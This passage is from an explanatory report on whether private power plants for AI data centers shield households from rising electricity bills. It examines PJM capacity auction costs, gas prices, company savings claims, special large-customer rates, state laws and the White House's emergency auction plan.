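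A data center that stays off the grid protects households only in the second case. In the first case, each household misses out on the $60 a year it would have saved if the data center had joined.

### Prices across the country

American households paid an average of 17.2 cents per kWh in 2025, up from 16.5 cents in 2024. The EIA expects 18.2 cents in 2026 and 18.7 cents in 2027. At those prices, a household using 10,000 kWh a year would pay $150 more in 2027 than in 2025. Consumer price data showed electricity prices up 6.3% over the past year when *Trump says deal on data centers will lower electricity prices* (Boak and Daly, 2026) reported on the pledge in March. By July the 12-month increase had slowed to 4%, still above general inflation, according to *GOP governors, utilities join Trump data center pledge* (Plautz, Colman and colleagues, 2026).

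Residential electricity rates rose 33% between 2019 and 2025, compared with 26% for commercial customers and 27% for industrial ones, according to a Berkeley Lab update reported by Utility Dive. After inflation, the average rate for all customers rose only 3%, and nearly all of that increase came in 2025.

Spending on power lines explains most of the recent growth in costs, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Retail Electricity Prices* (2026), a presentation prepared with the consulting firm Brattle. Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) projects that this spending will stay high through 2030 because utilities have to replace old equipment, prepare for extreme weather and serve new demand. A private power plant can reduce only the cost of serving new demand.

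The Berkeley presentation also found that prices have tended to fall in states where electricity use grew and rise in states where it shrank. Having many data centers didn't appear to change that pattern. S&P Global (2025) found "no distinct correlation" between data center development and rate increases at the state level, but warned that this could change as demand grows faster.

A study by Charles River Associates for the Edison Electric Institute, the trade group for investor-owned utilities, found that residential rates had roughly tracked inflation over five years, according to POWER Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades*. The study attributed the largest increases to wildfire spending in California and volatile wholesale prices in the Northeast. The trade group had an interest in the result because utilities profit from growing demand,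 but the finding is consistent with Berkeley's.

These state comparisons fit the cheaper case in the example, but they are weak evidence of how data centers affect household bills. Developers look for places with cheap, plentiful power, so low prices may attract data centers rather than result from them. An average price can also fall without helping any household. Brattle's *The Role of Load Growth in Electricity Price Trends* (Hledik 2026) uses an "all-in" price, which is all customers' bills divided by all electricity sold. If a state sells 100 TWh at 12 cents per kWh and data centers then buy another 10 TWh at 7 cents, this average drops to about 11.5 cents, even though households pay the same as before.

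The past may also be a poor guide. The Berkeley presentation gives recent trends in PJM as the example.

### Capacity costs in PJM

PJM buys capacity in auctions, normally three years ahead, based on a forecast of peak demand. The auction prices below come from the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026), and the data center demand in each forecast comes from the *Market Monitor Report* (2026) by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor.

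| Year of delivery, from June | Price per megawatt-day | Data center demand in forecast | Part above existing demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | $28.92 | – | – |
| 2025–26 | $269.92 | 7.9 GW | 4.7 GW |
| 2026–27 | $329.17 | 12.0 GW | 7.9 GW |
| 2027–28 | $333.44 | 17.1 GW | 13.0 GW |
| 2028–29 | $325.00 | 21.5 GW | 16.4 GW |

The last three prices would have been higher without a temporary cap.

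The monitor measures the effect of data centers by estimating what customers would have paid without them. In the latest auction, held in July 2026, data centers accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges, or 38%. Over the last four auctions, they accounted for 46%.

Much of this cost comes from data centers that don't exist yet. In the December 2025 auction, planned data centers accounted for $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion that the monitor attributed to all data centers, Utility Dive reported. If developers cancel those projects, other customers will still have paid higher prices because the demand forecast included them.

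Wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, up from $76.16 a year earlier. PJM's market monitor calculates that data centers' effect on capacity charges raised the 2026 price by $11.11, or nearly 11%. A household using 10,000 kWh a year would pay about $111 more a year if its supplier passed that increase on evenly.

This leaves out any effect on energy and transmission prices, as Utility Dive (2026) noted. Energy costs contributed $23.47 per megawatt-hour to the year's increase, more than the $13.22 from capacity. Data centers may have caused some of the increase in energy costs, but probably not all of it, because they run all year, while energy prices jumped in January and were much lower by March.

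How much of the capacity cost a household pays depends on its utility. Most utilities in Maryland and Pennsylvania don't own power plants and pass capacity charges straight to customers. Residential rates in those states rose 18.4% and 17.5% in the year to October 2025, the largest increases in the country. Customers of Dominion Energy, which owns its plants, saw only minor effects on their bills, although the capacity price in its area rose 798%.

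### What a private plant changes

A data center with an islanded plant doesn't take part in PJM's capacity market, so it adds nothing to these charges. It also avoids the cost of grid upgrades. These are the best reasons to think that private power protects households, and they apply most strongly where the grid is short of both lines and power plants. The benefit depends on forecasters knowing that the data center will stay off the grid, because if PJM still counts it in the forecast, customers pay for capacity that the data center will never use.

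The protection is weaker when a company keeps a grid connection for backup. Suppose the data center in the example makes most of its own electricity but wants the grid to cover its full demand if its plant fails. The utility must still spend the extra $400 million a year, but the data center buys only 0.5 TWh. If everyone paid the same price per kWh, network charges would rise to 6.8 cents, compared with 5.6 cents if the data center bought all its power from the grid. Charging customers for the capacity they reserve, as FERC has told PJM to do for its new services, can prevent this.

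Private gas plants can also raise household bills without a grid connection, because their demand for gas can push up its price. When an efficient combined-cycle plant sets the wholesale price of electricity, each $1 per MMBtu increase in the price of gas adds about $6.50 per megawatt-hour, or 0.65 cents per kWh. Many private plants use simple-cycle turbines, which burn more gas for the same output and so put more pressure on gas prices than a combined-cycle plant on the grid would.

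The gas plants operating or under construction in October 2026 would burn about 2 billion cubic feet a day if they averaged half their capacity. The United States produces roughly 120 billion cubic feet a day. If developers built all 115 GW they have announced, the figure would approach 12 billion, or nearly a tenth of production.

For now, other causes seem more important. Rhodium points to growing exports of liquefied natural gas, which expose American buyers to foreign prices and wars. The Berkeley presentation identifies gas as a cause of yearly swings in electricity prices, including the 2025 increase. In May 2026, the EIA expected the benchmark gas price to fall from $3.50 in 2026 to $3.18 in 2027, despite the growth in data centers.

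Competition for turbines and workers is harder to measure. Utilities need the same scarce turbines, electricians and boilermakers as data center developers. If a utility has to pay more for a turbine because developers are bidding for it, its customers repay the extra cost over decades. If the turbine arrives late, they may depend on older, more expensive plants in the meantime. An off-grid data center can cause both problems even though it isn't a customer of the utility.

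Private power has a clear advantage when a project fails. If the utility in the example spends the extra $400 million a year and the data center then closes, the remaining customers, who use 20 TWh a year, have to cover the full $1.4 billion. Their network charge rises to 7 cents per kWh, which adds $200 a year to the household's bill. When an off-grid data center fails, its investors and lenders bear the loss. Households are still exposed to this risk if a company uses a private plant only until its grid connection is ready, because the utility is building to serve it.

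### The promise of lower bills

Trump expects bills to fall. When technology companies signed the pledge in March 2026, he said prices were "going to be actually going down" (Colman, Miller and Long, 2026, *Trump and AI leaders tout his ‘build your own power plant’ pledge*). In July he said this would happen because the companies would "have a lot of electricity left over, and they'll put that into the grid" (Boak and Daly). But even if the owners of the private plants now running could sell all their surplus, it would average less than 0.2% of American electricity, too little to change national prices noticeably.

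The companies have a better argument for lower bills. Amazon says its agreement with the Indiana utility NIPSCO will save other customers about $1 billion over 15 years. Meta estimates the savings from its Louisiana operations at $650 million over the same period, and Google claims more than $1 billion in Arkansas. Meta's figure is about $43 million a year, or $43 a year per customer if a million customers shared it equally.

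These projections depend on the data centers being utility customers and the companies paying as promised for many years. A data center can reduce what others pay toward the utility's fixed costs only if it stays on the grid and pays more than it costs to serve. The companies' evidence for lower bills therefore supports that arrangement rather than the private power plants Trump described to Kudlow.

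Energy experts told Colman and colleagues that the pledge was unlikely to protect consumers from all the price increases that AI data centers cause. Joseph Bowring, the president of Monitoring Analytics, told Utility Dive that companies cannot keep the pledge in PJM under the current rules, because data centers raise the capacity price for everyone. Household bills could therefore rise even if a company paid for every line and substation it needed.

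Consumer and environmental advocates want binding rules. Jill Tauber of Earthjustice told Boak and Daly that "we urgently need strong policies and protections" to make data centers cover their own costs. The Edison Electric Institute welcomed the pledge and said it would help ensure that data centers pay a fair share.

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, did not sign the March pledge, but a promise it made in February addresses part of Bowring's objection. It said it would pay for grid upgrades, and would cover the effect of its demand on electricity prices until new supply was available. POWER Magazine reported that the company had not worked out how to do this for data centers it leases.

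### The forecast of a 40% increase

In July, the Associated Press reported that rising electricity demand could increase monthly bills by 15% to 40% by 2030. *Fortune* ran the story with only the higher number in the headline. The forecast comes from the consulting firm ICF, which published it in May 2025, before the pledge. It is not an estimate of what data centers will add to the average American bill.

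*Rising current* (Batra, Harris and colleagues, 2025) projects that residential rates at four utilities in New York, Michigan, California and Maryland will rise by 15% to 40% between 2025 and 2030, depending on the utility. The model covers demand from electric cars, heating and factories as well as data centers, and the results are not adjusted for inflation. The rates are prices per kWh, so a household that used less electricity would see a smaller increase in its bill.

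DTE Energy in Michigan had one of the steepest increases, from just over 20 cents per kWh to nearly 30, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *With US Electricity Demand Set to Skyrocket, the Call for Solutions Accelerates* (2025). ICF's range of 15% to 40% over five years works out to between just under 3% and about 7% a year, and the low end could be little more than inflation. The EIA's national forecast for 2025 to 2027 implies about 4.3% a year. If that rate continued to 2030, the total increase would be 23%, well within ICF's range.

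### Special rates and state laws

States can protect households without requiring data centers to build power plants. The most common method is a special rate for very large customers. By November 2025, a database run by the Smart Electric Power Alliance and the North Carolina Clean Energy Technology Center listed 66 such rates and service rules at 51 utilities in 34 states. Regulators had approved 36 of the 66.

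In the example, a special rate could charge the data center the full $400 million it adds to network costs. The data center would pay 8 cents per kWh, and everyone else would still pay 5. This would protect households as well as an off-grid plant would, provided the utility identifies all the costs. Regulators could also set the rate higher so that the data center helps pay for the existing network, which would lower other customers' charges. Microsoft supports a rate in Wisconsin that would charge large customers the full cost of serving them.

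Minimum payments help protect other customers if a data center closes early or uses less power than planned. Google's standard terms include long contracts, guaranteed minimum payments and collateral. If the example data center had to keep paying 80% of its $400 million a year after closing, other customers would cover the remaining $80 million, and their charge would be 5.4 cents instead of 7. But the protection ends with the contract, which may expire before the utility has recovered its costs.

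Some states have put this kind of protection into law. In May 2026, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida signed a law that he said would prevent utilities from passing data centers' energy costs on to households and small businesses. Such a law can work well in Florida because the state's regulated utilities own most of their power plants, and the state can decide which customers pay for a new one. But it can't stop data centers in other states from raising the price of natural gas, which produces most of Florida's electricity.

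State laws are less effective in PJM, where the regional auction sets the price of capacity. A state can order a utility to charge data centers more, but it can't remove their effect on the auction price.

### The White House's intervention in PJM

The Trump administration tried to deal with PJM's capacity problem before the Fox Business interview. On January 16, 2026, Energy Secretary Wright, Interior Secretary Doug Burgum and the governors of all 13 PJM states urged the grid operator to hold an emergency auction for new power plants. The plan was non-binding, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Pushes for Emergency Power Auction to Support AI Boom* (2026).

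The auction would support more than $15 billion of new plants by guaranteeing their revenue for 15 years. According to the Department of Energy's *Trump Administration Calls for Emergency Power Auction to Build Big Power Plants* (2026), data centers would pay for this unless they had bought new capacity themselves or agreed to cut their use when supplies ran short. This would give companies a financial reason to supply their own power without forcing them to. The plan also called for limits on what existing plants could earn, and PJM has since extended its price cap. In March, the White House said the intervention would drive "the single largest development of power plants in U.S. history."

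PJM planned to start taking offers on September 30, but the day before, FERC suspended the plan for five months. FERC had approved only part of it and was concerned about how PJM would divide the costs (Howland, 2026, *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). The Energy Department backed FERC's call for changes (Department of Energy, 2026, *Energy Department Supports FERC’s Call for PJM to Protect Ratepayers*).

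Under an amended plan from October 29, PJM would open bidding on March 1, 2027, and announce the results on May 10. It would pay an average of up to $555 per megawatt-day, about 70% more than the latest capacity price. PJM (2026) proposed dividing the cost among electricity suppliers according to the growth in large customers' demand in each area. A supplier that left PJM would have to keep paying until the contracts ended.

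The backstop auction may be very small. PJM originally wanted to buy about 6,800 MW, to match the shortfall in its July auction. *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that after utilities lowered their forecasts for large customers, analysts at the investment bank Jefferies said the target could be as low as 630 MW. At the maximum price, 6,800 MW would cost about $1.4 billion a year and 630 MW about $130 million. By comparison, the monitor attributed $6.3 billion of charges to data centers in the July auction alone.

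Bowring wants to take data centers out of the main auction. They would first try to arrange their own generation, and PJM would hold separate auctions for those that couldn't. This would protect other customers more fully than PJM's plan, under which PJM buys extra capacity but leaves data centers in the main auction, where they still raise the price for everyone.

Even under PJM's plan, a data center might not pay for the new plants. PJM can charge the companies that supply electricity, but it has no authority to divide their costs among retail customers. According to the American Public Power Association, PJM's board said that "state action will be essential." In a state without a suitable rate for large customers, a utility could spread the cost over household bills.
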